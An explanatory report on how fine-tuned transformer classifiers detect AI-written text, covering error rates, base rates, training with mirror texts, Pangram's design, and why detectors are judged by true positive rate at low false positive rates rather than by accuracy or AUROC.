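# Fine-tuned transformer classifiers for detecting AI-written text, and their accuracy at low false positive rates

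## What does an AI-text classifier do, and in what ways can it be wrong?

An AI-text classifier is a program that scores how likely it is that a language model wrote a piece of text. Teachers use these programs on student essays, and researchers use them on large collections of writing, such as college admissions essays, to estimate how much of the text is machine-written. Commercial products include Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai.

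A language model is a program that takes a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It generates text by repeatedly choosing one of the likelier tokens and adding it to the end. Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks that represent each token as a list of numbers and revise those numbers, layer by layer, using the other tokens in the text. Many AI-text classifiers are transformers too. Their makers usually take a network already trained on ordinary text and train it further ("fine-tune" it) on texts labeled "human" or "AI" until it returns a score.

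Someone then has to choose a threshold, the score above which a text is flagged. Commercial products often choose it for the user and show a label. GPTZero returns "AI", "Mixed" or "Human" with low, medium or high confidence, and Pangram returns similar labels without a confidence level for the document. The user still sets a threshold, in effect, by deciding which labels to act on. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested both products on essays that applicants submitted before the release of ChatGPT. Both rarely labeled these essays "AI". Counting GPTZero's "Mixed" labels and lower-confidence verdicts as flags too raised its false alarms per essay roughly tenfold.

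### Counting the errors

Take a pile of 1,000 essays. A language model wrote 100 of them and people wrote the other 900. A classifier with some fixed threshold flags 99 essays, and the counts come out like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI text | 90 (true positives) | 10 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Human text | 9 (false positives) | 891 (true negatives) | 900 |
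| Total | 99 | 901 | 1,000 |

The true positive rate (TPR), or recall, is the share of AI texts that the classifier flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of AI texts that it misses, here 10%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of human texts that it flags, here 9 of 900, or 1%. Each rate is calculated over only AI texts or only human texts, so none of them depends on the proportion of AI text in the pile.

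Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right, here 981 of 1,000, or 98.1% (though a program that never flagged anything would reach 90% on this pile). Precision is the share of flagged texts that are AI text, here 90 of 99, or about 91%. A teacher judging a flagged essay needs to know the precision, which depends on the base rate, the share of AI texts among all the texts being checked. The base rate in the pile above is 10%. If the same classifier, with the same TPR and FPR, checked 1,000 essays at a school where a language model wrote only 10 of them, it would catch 9 of those and flag about 10 of the 990 human ones, so a little under half of its flags would be correct.

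Emi and Spero (2024), who work for the company that sells Pangram, measured a 9.24% false positive rate for a competitor, Originality.ai, on their own benchmark of 1,976 documents. In *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, they argued that most of the texts Originality.ai flagged would be human-written, since people write the vast majority of documents in most applications. At that false positive rate, this is true whenever AI text makes up less than about 8% of the documents, even if the detector catches all of it.

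All the figures so far depend on one threshold. A stricter threshold might flag 70 of the AI essays and 1 human essay, while a looser one might flag 98 of the AI essays and 60 human ones. Because detectors can be set at different points on this trade-off, testers often compare them by their TPR at a fixed FPR. The classifier in the table has a TPR of 90% at 1% FPR.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes a classifier's performance across all thresholds in one number. The curve plots TPR against FPR as the threshold changes. AUROC equals the chance that a random AI text scores higher than a random human text, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The pile contains 100 × 900 = 90,000 such pairs. The 90 flagged AI essays all score higher than the 891 unflagged human essays, so 80,190 pairs are in the right order. The 10 missed AI essays all score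 lower than the 9 flagged human essays, so 90 pairs are in the wrong order. The order of the remaining pairs depends on individual scores that aren't in the table, so the AUROC could be anything from 0.891 to 0.999.

All of this assumes that each essay has a true label and that the tester knows it. To be confident that text is human, testers usually choose older writing. Epoch AI, a research group, built the human half of its June 2026 detector test from 495 passages published before 2022, and generated the AI passages itself. Newer text is harder to label. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) found that one detector flagged as AI 0.5% of 812 recent news articles that Pangram had labelled human. They could not tell which of the two was wrong, because nobody can check who wrote the articles.

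People disagree about how to classify AI-edited text, meaning human text that a model has revised. One benchmark that Desai and colleagues used counts a human document as AI prose even when the model changed very little. In its lightest version, the model changed a median of 2% of the words. Pangram labels a text AI-assisted only when the editing exceeds a certain amount. A verdict of "human" on a lightly polished essay is therefore a false negative by the benchmark's definition but correct by Pangram's. Desai and colleagues did not score Pangram on that category.

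### Other ways to detect AI text

A trained classifier learns the difference between human and AI text from labelled examples. Nobody has to specify the difference in advance, but the classifier depends on the examples it was trained on. Gromadzki, Wróblewska and Kaliska (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-Specific Fine-Tuning for Detecting AI-Generated Text*, describe fine-tuned classifiers as excellent when the test texts resemble the training texts, but prone to getting worse on unfamiliar language models, new subject areas and paraphrased text. According to Epoch AI, Pangram and Originality.ai are trained classifiers, while GPTZero relies on how predictable the words are and how much that predictability varies across the text.

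Zero-shot detectors need no labelled training texts, and most of them use this kind of predictability directly. The basic quantity is log-perplexity. For a text of *L* tokens it is

log PPL = −(1/*L*) × the sum, over all tokens, of log *P*(token | the tokens before it),

where *P* is the probability that some language model assigns. A token with probability 1/2 contributes 0.69 to the sum and a token with probability 1/1,000 contributes 6.9. Language models choose likely tokens, so AI text tends to have low perplexity, and the simplest zero-shot detector flags any text below some value. It can fail in both directions. Emi and Spero point out that the Declaration of Independence gets flagged, since language models have seen it in training and find every word of it probable. The opposite failure comes from odd prompts. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*,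 call it the "capybara problem": they had GPT-4 write a few sentences about a capybara who is an astrophysicist, and the text came out with a perplexity well above the average for human writing, because nothing in the text itself leads a model to expect capybaras and astrophysics together.

Their remedy, Binoculars, divides the text's log-perplexity by its cross-perplexity, which measures how improbable one model's next-token predictions are, on average, under a closely related model. A strange topic raises both numbers, so the ratio stays fairly steady. Binoculars flags texts that score below 0.901, so it caught the capybara passage, which scored 0.73. Hans and colleagues report that, over a range of document types, the method caught more than 90% of texts from ChatGPT and other models at an FPR of 0.01%, without training on any ChatGPT text.

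A newer zero-shot method is to ask a strong general-purpose model whether a human or an AI wrote the text. This used to work badly. On a sample of 860 documents, Desai and colleagues measured 55% accuracy on prose for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and 94% for Claude Fable 5.2. On their full collection of 36,427 documents, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram 4.1 each caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts. Of 9,687 English documents written by humans, Carbon wrongly flagged one and Pangram none. One of the study's co-authors works at Pangram Labs. The general-purpose models can also quote the passages that count for or against a human author, which Pangram does not do.

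Unlike a classifier, a watermark detector looks for a signal that the company running the language model put in the text deliberately. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that when several next words would do equally well, the model normally uses a random number to choose, but with a watermark it uses a secret key and the few preceding words. Readers don't notice the difference, but anyone with the key can test whether a text's word choices fit. A fit is evidence that Claude had a part in the text, but the lack of one proves little, because the text may come from another company's model, be too short, or be a rewrite. Puccetti (2026), in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, a study for the European Commission, adds that outsiders can sometimes learn a watermark and plant it in their own text. The EU has required providers to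 mark AI-generated content since August 2026, but a classifier can also judge unmarked text, because it needs neither a key nor the cooperation of the company behind the model.

### Early detectors from OpenAI, 2019 and 2023

In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages of increasing size. Its report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) compares detection methods on mixtures of GPT-2 output and human web text, where guessing would be 50% accurate. A simple classifier based on counts of words and word pairs was 88% accurate on the smallest GPT-2 and 74% on the largest. Those figures rose to 97% and 93% when GPT-2 could choose only among the 40 most likely tokens at each step. On that easier output, a zero-shot check based on the total probability GPT-2 assigned to a text was less accurate than the word-count classifier, at 83% to 85%. The best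 results came from fine-tuning RoBERTa, a transformer trained to fill in hidden words rather than generate text, which detected the largest GPT-2's output with about 95% accuracy.

That figure depended on the text being tested. OpenAI tested its detectors on sets of 5,000 web texts and 5,000 GPT-2 texts. A detector trained on the largest model's output under the 40-token limit got 99% right on more of the same, but only about 50% on text the same model had written without the limit. Training on a more varied kind of output largely fixed this. Accuracy also depended on length, passing 90% only at around 70 English words. OpenAI considered even 95% "not high enough accuracy for standalone detection" and advised combining the detector with metadata and human judgment. In the toy pile, if the errors fell evenly on both kinds of text, a 95% detector would flag 95 AI essays and 45 human ones.

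OpenAI released another detector after ChatGPT. *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) announced the public tool on January 31, 2023. It was a language model fine-tuned on pairs of human and AI texts on the same topic, with AI texts from several companies' models. OpenAI set the threshold to keep false positives low, but on a "challenge set" of English texts the tool still flagged 9% of the human texts and caught 26% of the AI ones. At those rates, it would flag 26 AI essays and 81 human ones among the 1,000 essays, for a precision of about 24% and an accuracy of 84.5%, lower than the 90% accuracy of flagging nothing. Ordinary essays may well have been easier than a challenge set, so these figures probably understate how well the tool would have done on them.

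OpenAI warned in its announcement that the tool was very unreliable below 1,000 characters, did significantly worse outside English, and could be extremely confident in a wrong answer when a text differed a lot from the training data. No detector of this kind can reliably classify a text that would be the same whoever wrote it, such as a list of the first 1,000 prime numbers. OpenAI withdrew the classifier on July 20, 2023, citing its "low rate of accuracy".

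Older free detectors stayed in circulation. In the working paper *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, the commercial detectors Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai all did better than an open-source RoBERTa detector. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, reports that the RoBERTa detector was close to random guessing in many cases, and that the researchers judged it "unsuitable for high-stakes applications". Detectors have changed greatly since OpenAI's attempts. In Epoch AI's June 2026 test, Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the 495 human passages. Of the 297 AI passages written from a plain prompt, Pangram missed none and GPTZero missed two.

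## How is a language model turned into a classifier?

The last layer of a language model turns each token's list of numbers into probabilities for the next token. To build a classifier, developers replace that layer with a much smaller one that outputs a score, then fine-tune the network. OpenAI built its RoBERTa detector this way in 2019. Classifiers in 2026 use the same method, usually with much larger networks.

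### From tokens to a score

A program called a tokenizer splits a 300-word essay into about 400 tokens, and the network starts with one vector (a list of numbers) for each token. Masrour, Thai and Emi (2026) report in *Seeing in Pangram Space* that each vector has 5,120 numbers in Pangram 3.3.2, which their company released in May 2026. Each layer revises every vector using the vectors of other tokens, so the word "bank" ends up with different numbers in an essay about rivers than in one about loans.

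The last layer still outputs 400 vectors, but the classifier needs one summary of the whole text. In RoBERTa and other encoders, each token's vector depends on the tokens before and after it. These models put a special marker token at the front of each text, and developers usually use that token's final vector as the summary. In decoders, the kind of transformer that generates text, each token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's vector reflects the whole text. Gromadzki and colleagues wanted to classify each token, so they attached a copy of this last vector to every other token's vector. They also padded short texts on the left so that the last position always held a real token.

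Call the numbers in the summary vector *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on. The new last layer, the linear head, multiplies each of them by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant *b*:

*z* = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *b*

The total *z*, called the logit, can be any number, positive or negative. A fixed formula squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1:

score = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*))

A logit of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a logit of 4.6 gives 0.99, and a logit of −4.6 gives 0.01. Raising the score from 0.99 to 0.999 takes an increase of another 2.3 in the logit. Near 0 and 1, even large changes in the logit barely change the score, so a threshold such as 0.9999 (a logit of 9.2) is less extreme than it looks.

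A score of 0.99 means a 99% chance that the text is AI-written only if the classifier is well calibrated and the texts it checks contain the same share of AI text as its training set. If half of the training texts were AI-written, 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1 at that share. In the toy pile, where one essay in ten is AI-written, the same evidence gives odds of 11 to 1, or about 92%.

### What training changes

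The weights in the new head start out random. Training adjusts them to reduce the loss, a number that measures how bad the scores are. The usual choice is binary cross-entropy. For a text with score *p* and label *y* (1 for AI text, 0 for human text) it is

loss = −[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)].

One of the two terms in the cross-entropy loss is always zero. The loss for an AI text is 0.01 if the text scores 0.99, 0.69 if it scores 0.5 and 4.6 if it scores 0.01. The derivative of the loss with respect to the logit is *p* − *y*, which determines how strongly each text changes the weights. A human text that scores 0.99 has 99 times the effect of an AI text with the same score, in the opposite direction. Texts that the classifier already gets right barely change the weights. Emi and Spero found that most of their texts became easy after a few examples and training stalled, so they searched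 for human texts that the classifier wrongly flagged.

Developers also have to choose which weights to train. Freezing the language model (the "backbone") and training only the head, as Gromadzki and colleagues did, takes the fewest resources, but the head can then only recombine what the language model already computes. At the other extreme, developers can train every weight, which takes a lot of memory when the backbone has billions of them.

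Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, falls in between. It freezes each original weight matrix *W* and adds a small trainable correction, so that the layer uses *W* + *BA*. A 5,120 by 5,120 *W* contains 26.2 million numbers. With a rank of 16, *B* is 5,120 by 16 and *A* is 16 by 5,120, for a total of 163,840 trainable numbers, or 0.6% as many. The correction can still change what every layer computes, but only in a limited number of directions. A variant called QLoRA saves more memory by storing the frozen weights at low precision. Emi, Thai and colleagues (2026) report in *Pangram 3.1* that the company trained that version with QLoRA on all layers, which took three days on eight Nvidia H100 chips.

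### Pairing human and AI texts

Training can lower the loss by using any difference between the human and AI texts, even one unrelated to AI. If the human texts are 60-word restaurant reviews and the AI texts are 400-word essays, length alone will bring the loss close to zero, and the classifier will then flag people who write long reviews.

Emi and Spero describe a careless way to build a training set, which is to collect some human documents and prompt a language model to generate an equal number. The language model then determines the topics, lengths and level of sophistication of its documents, and the classifier can learn to rely on all of these. Chatbots also often open with a title or a line such as "Sure, here is an essay about…". If those openings stay in the training set, the classifier may learn to detect little else, and anyone can delete them before submitting an essay.

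Their remedy is the mirror text, an AI text that matches one particular human text in topic and length. For a 90-word, two-star review of a place called Harbor Café, their template would produce this prompt:

> Write a 2 star review for Harbor Café. Make the review around 90 words long.

For a human essay, the language model first suggests a title, then writes an essay under that title at about the same length. For a Wikipedia article, the prompt may include the first sentences of the original and ask for a continuation, which pushes the language model toward the original's style and makes the pair harder to tell apart. Emi and Spero tuned the prompts by hand for each kind of text, told the model to leave out titles and word counts, and filtered out the obvious signs of AI writing that remained. In their benchmark, they also standardized quotation marks and spacing and removed emojis so that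 detectors could not rely on formatting.

Gromadzki and colleagues paired their texts in a similar way, building prompts from each human text. They wrote the first words of the language model's reply themselves, which made it easy to separate the text they wanted from any extra commentary. They also varied the sampling settings and gave each of their 21 language models an equal share of the tokens.

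Mirroring leaves some mismatches between the human and AI texts. Emi and Spero used only human texts from 2021 or earlier, to keep AI text out, so almost all their AI texts are newer than their human ones, and a classifier could learn to treat newer text as AI-written. Desai and colleagues found more false positives on newer text, but some of those texts may really be AI-written. If a mirror opens with the original author's sentences, those human sentences are also labeled as AI text unless the developers remove them.

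In *EditLens*, Thai, Emi and colleagues (2025) extended the method to AI-edited text. They took human reviews, news, stories and educational articles, made a mirror of each, and had three commercial models revise the originals using 303 editing prompts. The training set had 60,000 texts, and they estimated that the whole dataset cost about $530. They labeled human texts 0, mirrors 1, and edited texts in between, according to how much each differed from its original.

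They measured that distance in two ways. One compares embeddings, vectors that represent the meaning of a whole text. The other, called soft n-grams, counts what share of the phrases in the edited text have a close match in the original, so an edit that only deletes sentences counts as no change. To check the measures, three people who work with AI text every day looked at 100 pairs of edited texts and picked the more heavily edited one in each. Leaving out ties, their agreement with either measure was about 0.67, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is decent agreement, but the labels are still only a rough estimate of what a reader would call heavy editing.

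The classifier receives the edited text without the original. In the best versions, the head assigns a probability to each of four levels of editing, and the final score is the average of the levels weighted by those probabilities. The training loss has the same form as before, with four categories instead of two. Pangram built its version 3.0 on this design and demonstrated it on a paragraph about the novelist Kazuo Ishiguro. The score was 0.52 after ChatGPT cleaned the paragraph up for a journal, 0.79 after it made the language "more vibrant" and 0.89 after it rewrote the text in Ishiguro's style.

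### Choosing a backbone

Many academic detectors use encoders such as RoBERTa (2019), which takes at most 512 tokens at a time. DeBERTa (2020) has a similar design but uses separate vectors for a token's content and its position. ModernBERT (2024) accepts up to 8,192 tokens, enough for most essays in one pass. Common versions of these models have at most a few hundred million weights, so they take little compute to train and run.

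Decoders are available in much larger sizes than encoders and have usually been trained on far more text, often in many languages. Emi and colleagues attribute Pangram 3.1's ability to handle languages it does not officially support to its backbone. Thai and colleagues tried Llama and Mistral backbones with 3 to 24 billion weights, using QLoRA to fit each one on a single GPU. They got their best results from the 24-billion-weight Mistral Small.

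Pangram has published a smaller related model, which its *Model Card for editlens_Llama-3.2-3B* describes as an adapter for Meta's 3-billion-weight Llama-3.2-3B, trained with the EditLens method, for English text and non-commercial use. Anyone who accepts the terms can download and inspect it, unlike the company's commercial models. An online demo of *EditLens* runs a version built on RoBERTa-large, with a warning not to use it for consequential judgments about real people.

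The *Pangram 4 Technical Report* by Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues (2026) describes Pangram's newest design, and Utomo (2026), in *Pangram 4*, goes through the accompanying model card. The backbone is an open-weight mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has many parallel blocks and sends each token through only a few of them, so the model can hold many more weights without a matching rise in computation. Pangram doesn't name the backbone or give its size, although The Decoder reports in *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake* that it is six times larger than the previous one. Training used LoRA in two stages and took four days on eight H100 chips.

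### Long documents and the final verdict

Pangram 4 processes 512 tokens at a time, or somewhat under 400 English words. It cuts longer documents into overlapping windows. If each window started 256 tokens after the last one, seven windows would cover a 2,000-token essay, and most tokens would fall into two of them. (The real overlap may be different.)

The software then combines the windows' scores. The simplest rule flags the document if any window scores above the threshold, but every extra window adds another chance of a false alarm. With seven windows and an FPR of 0.1% for each, the rule would flag about 0.7% of human essays if the errors were independent. Averaging the scores avoids this, but can miss a single AI-written paragraph in a long essay.

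Pangram 3.1 scored overlapping windows of text. It then scored smaller windows around places where the scores were uncertain or neighboring windows had conflicting scores, to find the boundary between human and AI text. Finally, it combined the results into sentence scores and grouped similar neighboring sentences.

Pangram 4 has four heads on the same backbone. One rates the whole window on a 15-step scale of AI involvement. Another labels each token as human, AI-assisted or AI-generated. A third estimates whether the window mixes sources. The fourth looks for traces of "humanizers", tools that rewrite AI text to get it past detectors, but it does not affect the verdict. Where windows overlap, the software averages the predictions for each token.

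A conditional random field then turns these predictions into a consistent sequence of labels. It scores every possible sequence by adding the evidence for each label at each token and a penalty or bonus for each pair of neighboring labels, and picks the sequence with the highest score. For example, if each change of label subtracts 4 points, marking part of a human passage as AI subtracts 8, because the label changes twice. A single token with 1 point of evidence for AI therefore stays labeled human, while a run of 60 tokens with half a point each adds up to 30 and is labeled AI. Finally, the software rounds the labels to whole sentences, with a minimum run of about two sentences.

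The document is classified as human if at least 90% of its characters are labeled human, as AI if at least 80% are labeled AI-generated, and as mixed otherwise. A document can therefore be classified as human even if it contains some AI text. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) reports a test on a 2024 journal article that openly included passages by ChatGPT. Pangram 4.1 scored the article as 93% human and marked segments containing some of the ChatGPT passages as human with high confidence. In the same trials, identical sentences changed category when the text around them changed, because each token's vector depends on its neighbors and on where the window begins.

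Pangram 4 also returns a score for AI involvement, which equals the probability of "AI-generated" plus half the probability of "AI-assisted". This score is not the confidence behind the label, which comes from the sequence step. Glickenhaus and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.9916, an FPR of 0.0041% and an FNR of 0.3396%. These figures must come from different outputs or different test sets, because a single score that catches 99.66% of AI texts at that FPR would have an AUROC of at least about 0.9966 on the same test set.

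### What the classifier picks up on

A classifier of this kind learns its cues during training, without anyone specifying them. Masrour and colleagues say that Pangram uses no perplexity measure or hand-made features, so the evidence about its cues is indirect.

Some differences between human and AI text are simple enough to count. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, calculated 14 plain features, such as sentence length and the share of punctuation, for about 45,000 human texts and texts from eight open-weight models. A linear classifier using only these features was more than 90% accurate in almost every condition, but only 79% accurate on text from OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. The most reliable cues were lexical diversity (how varied the vocabulary is), which averaged two standard deviations higher in AI text, and the entropy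 of the word counts (how evenly a text spreads its words), which averaged one standard deviation higher. AI text can be varied in this sense and still be predictable to a language model. Some of the gap in diversity may come from length, since long texts repeat more words and Shan and colleagues capped the AI texts at 1,024 tokens but not the human ones.

Experienced readers can also name cues that a text is AI-written. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* (2025), by Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, the majority vote of five frequent users classified almost all of 300 articles correctly, as accurately as Pangram. One of them recognized a GPT-4o article from its conclusion, which used the phrases "testament" and "beacon of hope and inspiration". Pangram may rely on the same cues, but equal accuracy doesn't prove that it does.

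Masrour and colleagues studied Pangram 3.3.2 with linear probes, which are small classifiers trained on the vectors from a single layer. On a test set of only 100 texts, a probe on layer 2 told human from AI text with 83% accuracy, and accuracy reached 100% by layer 24. The layer 2 result suggests that word choice alone is enough to classify most texts, as it was for OpenAI's word-count classifier in 2019. Another probe identified which of six model families had written a text with 91% accuracy, though Pangram's training labels never included the family. Version 3.2 encoded the families less clearly than 3.1 but was better at telling human from AI text, so detection doesn't seem to depend on information about the family.

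A probe can show that information is present in the vectors, but the head may not use it. The classifier can't be asked to explain its verdicts, because its developers removed the layer that produced words. It computes each verdict from a sum over thousands of numbers, and no single one stands for something like "uses 'testament' too often". Masrour (2026), in *Pangram Space*, calls such networks "highly accurate, but mysterious and hard to explain". Pangram's product shows users a list of "AI Phrases" that are more common in AI text, but these come from a separate frequency list and are not features that the model uses. A student who sees them highlighted may therefore not be seeing the reasons for the verdict.

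Someone who wants to know why a text was flagged can still experiment, for instance by deleting a paragraph and running the classifier again. If the score drops, the paragraph mattered in that text, though it might make no difference in another.

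## Why judge a detector at a fixed low false positive rate instead of by accuracy?

A school has 10,000 essays to check, and a language model wrote 1,000 of them. The school can choose between two detectors. Detector A has a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 5%. Detector B has a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 0.1%.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI essays caught | 950 | 600 |
| AI essays missed | 50 | 400 |
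| Human essays falsely flagged | 450 | 9 |
| Accuracy | 95.0% | 95.9% |
| Precision | 68% | 98.5% |

Detectors A and B differ in accuracy by less than one percentage point, yet A falsely flags 50 times as many students. Accuracy counts a missed AI essay and a false accusation as one error each, so B's 350 extra misses offset most of A's 441 extra false accusations.

Accuracy also depends on the mix of texts in the test. If π is the base rate, then

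accuracy = π × TPR + (1 − π) × (1 − FPR).

Many tests use equal numbers of human and AI texts. On such a set, A would still be 95% accurate, but B would drop to 80%. B is more accurate than A only when AI text makes up less than about 12% of the texts. Changing the share of AI text in a test set can therefore reverse a ranking by accuracy.

### Precision and the base rate

Precision follows from the same three numbers:

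precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR).

If a language model wrote only 1% of the 10,000 essays, A flags 95 of the 100 AI essays and 495 of the 9,900 human ones, for a precision of 16%. B flags 60 AI essays and about 10 human ones, for a precision of 86%. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, works through a detector with A's error rates and adds that its precision is 95% if half of the essays are AI text.

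Real base rates have changed a lot in a few years. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, GPTZero gave its strictest label ("AI" with high confidence) to 0.1% of the essays from 2020 and 29.4% of those from 2025. Practically all the 2020 flags must have been false. The label's highest false positive rate in the three years before ChatGPT was 0.3%, and if that rate still held in 2025, false flags could make up at most about 1% of that year's flags (0.3 divided by 29.4). This calculation doesn't need the TPR, but it assumes that human applicants in 2025 wrote much as they had before.

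Precision depends on the base rate, which differs between users and which few of them know. Testers can instead publish the TPR and FPR, which each user can combine with a guess at their own base rate to estimate precision.

### How much a flag should change your mind

Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds. A 10% chance that an essay is AI text is odds of 1 to 9. After a flag,

new odds = old odds × TPR/FPR.

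TPR/FPR is the likelihood ratio of a flag, or how many times as often the detector flags an AI text as a human one. It is 19 for A and 600 for B. If the odds that a text is AI-written are 1 to 9, a flag from A raises them to 19 to 9, or 68%, and a flag from B raises them to 600 to 9, or 98.5%. For the classifier that OpenAI released in 2023, the ratio on OpenAI's own challenge set was 26/9, or about 2.9. A flag from that tool would have raised an even chance that a text was AI-written to 74%.

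Testers care so much about the FPR because lowering it can raise the ratio far more than raising the TPR can. Even a TPR of 100%, the maximum, would raise B's ratio only 1.7 times, while cutting A's FPR from 5% to 0.1% would raise A's ratio 50 times. For 99% of flagged essays to be AI text when 10% of all essays are, the ratio has to be 891, which a detector with a TPR of 90% reaches at an FPR of about 0.1%. When 1% of essays are AI text, the same detector needs an FPR of about 0.01%.

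When a detector doesn't flag an essay, that also changes the odds that the essay is AI text, multiplying them by (1 − TPR)/(1 − FPR), which is 1/19 for A and 0.4 for B. An essay that B leaves unflagged still has a 4% chance of being AI text, down from 10%, so B is poor at clearing people of suspicion.

These ratios are averages over all flagged texts. A score just above the threshold is weaker evidence than an extreme one, so a teacher who can see the score can judge an essay more accurately than the average ratio allows. A calibrated score of 0.99 from a detector trained on balanced data has a likelihood ratio of 99. At a base rate of 5% (odds of 1 to 19), that score means an 84% chance that the essay is AI text, and at 1% only a 50% chance. Adjusting for the 5% base rate is equivalent to subtracting 2.9 (the natural logarithm of 19) from the score's logit of 4.6.

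Schnell imagines an instructor who pastes a student's essay into a detector and gets back "98% AI-generated". The instructor will probably read this as the chance that the student cheated. But the number could also be the share of sentences that look like AI text, or a rank within some reference collection, and then the instructor can't apply Bayes' rule to it directly. Even a real probability would be below 100% unless no human could have written the text, which Schnell calls "an audacious claim" for ordinary prose.

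### Many essays by one student

Students hand in more than one essay. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in *k* essays is

1 − (1 − FPR)^*k*.

If errors are independent, a student who writes 20 essays without AI has a 64% chance of being falsely flagged at least once at an FPR of 5%, 18% at 1%, and 2% at 0.1%. *Contra generative AI detection in higher education assessments* (2023) uses this argument against relying on detectors with a 1% FPR. *Accused* (2023), a study of how students respond to allegations of using ChatGPT, uses the much lower rate of 0.02% that Copyleaks claims for its detector. Even at that rate, a university with 20,000 students who each submit 20 assignments a year would get about 80 false flags annually, compared with 4,000 at 1%.

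The independence assumption may fail because one student's essays have the same author and often the same style. The admissions data can be used to test it, since each applicant wrote five essays. Counting every "AI" or "Mixed" label as a flag, GPTZero flagged 1.4% of the 2020 essays. If those errors were independent, 6.8% of applicants would have had at least one essay flagged, and the actual figure was 6.4%. Counted the same way, Pangram flagged 2.8% of the 2022 essays and at least one essay from 11.9% of applicants, compared with a predicted 13.2%. So the errors were close to independent, with a slight tendency to fall on the same people.

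Whether a detector's errors are independent matters most when a teacher sees a second flag for the same student. If they are, two flags from A multiply the odds of AI use by 19 × 19 = 361, which raises a 10% suspicion to 98%. If A is triggered by the student's normal writing style, the second flag adds almost no evidence. The applicants wrote their five essays for a single program, so the data can't rule out that a few students' ordinary style repeatedly triggers the detector.

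### What AUROC leaves out

AUROC doesn't solve these problems, even though it depends on neither the threshold nor the base rate. A and B could be the same classifier with two different thresholds, in which case their AUROC would be identical and wouldn't help a school choose between 450 false accusations and 9.

AUROC is the average TPR over all FPRs from 0 to 100%, and most of those FPRs are too high for practical use. Suppose 1% of human essays score higher than every AI essay, and the rest score lower than all of them. A random AI essay then scores higher than a random human essay 99% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.99. But any threshold low enough to catch a single AI essay also flags that 1% of human essays, so the detector catches no AI essays at any FPR below 1%.

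In general, a given AUROC guarantees a TPR of at least

1 − (1 − AUROC)/FPR

at a chosen FPR. An AUROC of 0.999 guarantees that the detector catches at least 90% of AI texts at an FPR of 1%, but at 0.1% it guarantees nothing.

In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, GPTZero's AUROC on text from GPT-4.1 was between 0.985 and 1, depending on the genre. Yet it missed every one of those texts when the false positive rate (FPR) was limited to 0.5%. When the limit was 1%, it missed only 0.2%. Its FPR was 0.71% at every threshold tested between 0.1 and 0.9, so about 14 of the 1,992 human passages probably tied with the AI texts at the very top of the scale, where no threshold can separate them. The result also shows that a single fixed FPR can mislead. A detector that falsely flags 0.71% of human texts and misses 0.2% of AI texts is a good one, but its true positive rate of zero at 0.5%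 FPR, read alone, makes it look worthless. Testers can avoid this by reporting the true positive rate at several FPRs.

Less extreme gaps are common. In *Once a Response, Always a Response*, Bao, Ren and colleagues (2026) compared their own zero-shot detector, EchoPrompt, with an earlier one, IRM. Their average AUROCs were close, at 0.956 and 0.949, but at an FPR of 1%, EchoPrompt caught 82% of AI texts and IRM caught 73%, so IRM missed about 50% more.

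The gap can be larger still. In *ARB*, a benchmark that includes AI-rewritten text, Perrone and Romano (2026) found that the zero-shot detector Fast-DetectGPT had an AUROC of 0.874 on AI-rewritten human text but caught only 31% of it at an FPR of 1%. An older RoBERTa classifier did little better than guessing on ordinary AI text, with an AUROC of 0.569, and caught 1.9% of it. The two measures can also rank detectors differently. On ordinary AI text, Fast-DetectGPT had a higher AUROC than Binoculars (0.990 against 0.983), but Binoculars caught slightly more at an FPR of 1% (93.5% against 91.2%). Hans and colleagues noted in 2024 that AUROC was often uncorrelated with the TPR at FPRs below 1%. *Beyond Easy Wins* (2025) describes the opposite problem, in which a gap in AUROC exaggerates the difference between detectors that do equally well in practice.

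AUROC also depends only on the order of the scores. Adding 5 to every logit leaves it unchanged, but a human text with a logit of −2 (a score of 0.12) would move to 3 (a score of 0.95), and a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 would flag it. In *Specificity Bias and the Wikipedia Paradox* (2026), a RoBERTa classifier had an AUROC of 0.995 on texts from outside its training domain, but its logits had shifted so far that it needed a new threshold. The same network trained on another dataset had an AUROC of 0.806 and falsely flagged many human texts. Moving its threshold couldn't fix that, because the scores of human and AI texts overlapped too much. AUROC helps distinguish a classifier that needs a new threshold from one that separates the two kinds of text poorly.

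The partial AUROC is a compromise that covers only the low end of the FPR range. *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (2026) averages the TPR over FPRs from 0 to 5%. The invented detector with an AUROC of 0.99 would score 0.80 on this measure. That is a better warning, but it still doesn't show that the detector catches nothing below an FPR of 1%.

### Where the measure came from

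Computer security researchers have long reported detection rates at low false positive rates. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argued that machine-learning researchers who study privacy should do the same. In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to work out whether a particular record, such as one patient's file, was in a model's training data. Most earlier papers had evaluated these attacks by accuracy or AUROC.

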